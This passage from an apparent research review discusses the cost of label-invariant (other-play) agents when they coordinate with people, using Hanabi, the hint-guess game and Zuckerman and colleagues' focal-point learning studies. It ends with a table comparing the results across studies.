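In Hanabi, agents lose little by ignoring colours, because every hint must be true and so is informative whatever the colours are called. The hint-guess game in *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) has no such rule. One player knows which of the other's cards is the target and may show any card of their own as a hint. People would show a copy of the target card if they had one.

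If the cards are dealt at random, renaming the first player's cards without renaming the second's changes neither the rules nor the payoffs. The resemblance between the hint and the target is therefore only a label under the definition used for the lever game. An agent trained by other-play with all such renamings could not use the one clue that people find obvious.

Researchers applying other-play to Hanabi have usually relabelled only the five colours, but people also rely on a card's place in the hand and on the timing of hints. In the games that Fukushima and colleagues studied, people were more likely to play a card if a recent hint had pointed to it, even after controlling for the card's literal risk, its position and the number of hints about it. They also suggest that human pairs may have a convention of playing the newest card.

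In games between people, these unstated cues helped players avoid many failed plays. Only 5.3% of their plays failed, but 15.6% would have failed if they had always chosen the card that was safest according to the literal information. When people played with Outer, 34.4% of their plays failed, about the same as the 35.8% that would have failed if they had always chosen the safest card.

Habits that help people coordinate with each other can mislead them when their partner doesn't share those habits. When human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed to, 22% of the plays failed, compared with the 69% expected from the literal information alone. When people played such cards with AI partners, 84% failed, compared with an expected 72%.

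An estimate of what an agent would lose by ignoring colours is a lower limit on what it would lose by ignoring both colours and positions. Every policy that ignores both also ignores colours, so the stricter rule leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from. Its best score therefore can't go up, while the best score without any restriction stays the same.

Even if the positions have no shared names, a player still knows from the history of the game which card they drew last and which card the last hint pointed to. An invariant agent could therefore follow the rule "play the newest card", but it could equally follow "play the oldest card", and relabelling gives it no reason to choose the rule that people use. As with repeating and switching in the two-lever game, the agent needs something besides the symmetries to choose between them.

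Ignoring colours in Hanabi may hurt coordination much less than ignoring every label that people use, so the 1.6 points could understate the general effect of ignoring labels. But an other-play agent's low scores with people can overstate the effect of ignoring colours, because the agent may also lose points by using its own learned code for positions.

### Agents that learn focal points

Simple matching games avoid most of these complications, because a player who ignores all the differences between the options can only choose at random. Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010), in *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, trained agents to match people in three such games:

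- In the first, players chose one of three identical piles of money on a coloured five-by-five grid. More than 275 people played about 3,000 rounds online.
- In the second, 82 students chose one of five election candidates, who differed in sex, age, height and profession.
- In the third, 78 students chose one of seven shapes in a row of circles, rectangles and triangles.

The researchers used two-thirds of the answers for training and the rest for testing. One agent learned directly from a description of each board or list. A second had no training and used fixed rules that favoured options that were first, central, extreme or unique. The third rated each option by these four rules and learned from the human answers how much weight to give each rule.

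The agent that learned from raw descriptions did only slightly better than chance. Adding the four rules raised its accuracy by 28 percentage points in the pile game, 22 in the election and 18 in the shape game. It also cut the training time for the pile game from four hours to three minutes. Even thousands of human answers were therefore not enough without a description of the features that tend to make an option stand out.

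When one pile stood out most strongly by the four rules, the third agent predicted people's choices 78% of the time. The rules also helped when the researchers tested the same agents on a board with different dimensions and with textures in place of colours. There, the third agent matched people about 62% of the time, the one with fixed rules about 45%, and the one trained on raw descriptions no more often than chance (33%). Knowing what generally stands out thus raised the match rate by about 12 points, and learning how people weigh these cues raised it by another 17.

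If a match is worth 1, an agent that has to choose among the three piles at random loses at least 0.29 on the changed board when all its partners are people. The loss could be larger because a better agent might match people more than 62% of the time. In a harder version with eight meeting places, the learning agent matched people 34% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice, so the loss is at least about 0.22.

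These estimates assume that invariance rules out all four cues. An agent that knows the layout but ignores the names of the colours could still find the only pile on its kind of square, or a pile exactly between the other two, and would then lose less. As in Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's example, the loss depends on what the designer includes in the description of the game.

Zuckerman and colleagues compared their agents' choices with answers that people had already given, so no one played with an agent directly. In a game with one simultaneous choice, this affects the score only if people would have chosen differently with a machine. The scoring may have slightly inflated the agents' results, because when several people had played exactly the same board or list, the researchers counted only the majority's choice as correct.

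Zuckerman and colleagues also found that small changes in presentation could reverse the majority's choice. When the question was "Heads or tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads. When it was "Tails or heads?", only 13 of 29 did. An agent that always said heads would match 77% of people in the first group but only 45% in the second, less than the 50% it would average by tossing a coin. An agent that said whichever side the question named first would match 77% and 55%.

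The players' background also affected their choices. Schelling had asked people to try to mark the same square in a four-by-four grid, and 24 of 41 chose the upper-left corner. Of the 81 students Zuckerman and colleagues tested, 40 chose the upper-left corner and 32 chose the upper-right, possibly because the students wrote from right to left. In a separate trial of the pile game, computer science students preferred piles in the same row or column as the starting point, even when another pile was closer. Some worked in robotics and explained that turning uses a lot of a robot's resources.

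### What each comparison isolates

A positive difference means the first option in the comparison did better. When all partners are people, ignoring every feature that distinguishes the options reduces performance by at least the amounts in the last two rows.

| Study | Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Other-play or self-play agent, with people | +6.6 points out of 25 | The advantage of an invariant agent over one with an arbitrary convention |
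| Kantack | Agent tuned to a clone of one person or off-belief agent, with people | About +4 points out of 25 | No single factor, because the agents differ in design as well as in human data |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Agent with full human data or other-play agent, with simulated people | +8.7 points out of 25 | The combined effect of human data and a different training method |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Agent with full human data or level-4 off-belief agent, with simulated people | +1.6 points out of 25 | The closest estimate of the price of colour invariance, but it may include conventions that don't depend on colour |
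| Fukushima and colleagues | Full or Outer as the partner of a person | +17.9 percentage points in the convention gap | The effect of a partner that reasons about intent, not the effect of labels |
| Zuckerman and colleagues | Learning agent or random choice among three piles on a changed board | About +29 percentage points in matches | The price of ignoring position, texture and distance |
| Zuckerman and colleagues | Learning agent or random choice among eight meeting places | About +22 percentage points in matches | The price of ignoring position and the pictures on the squares |
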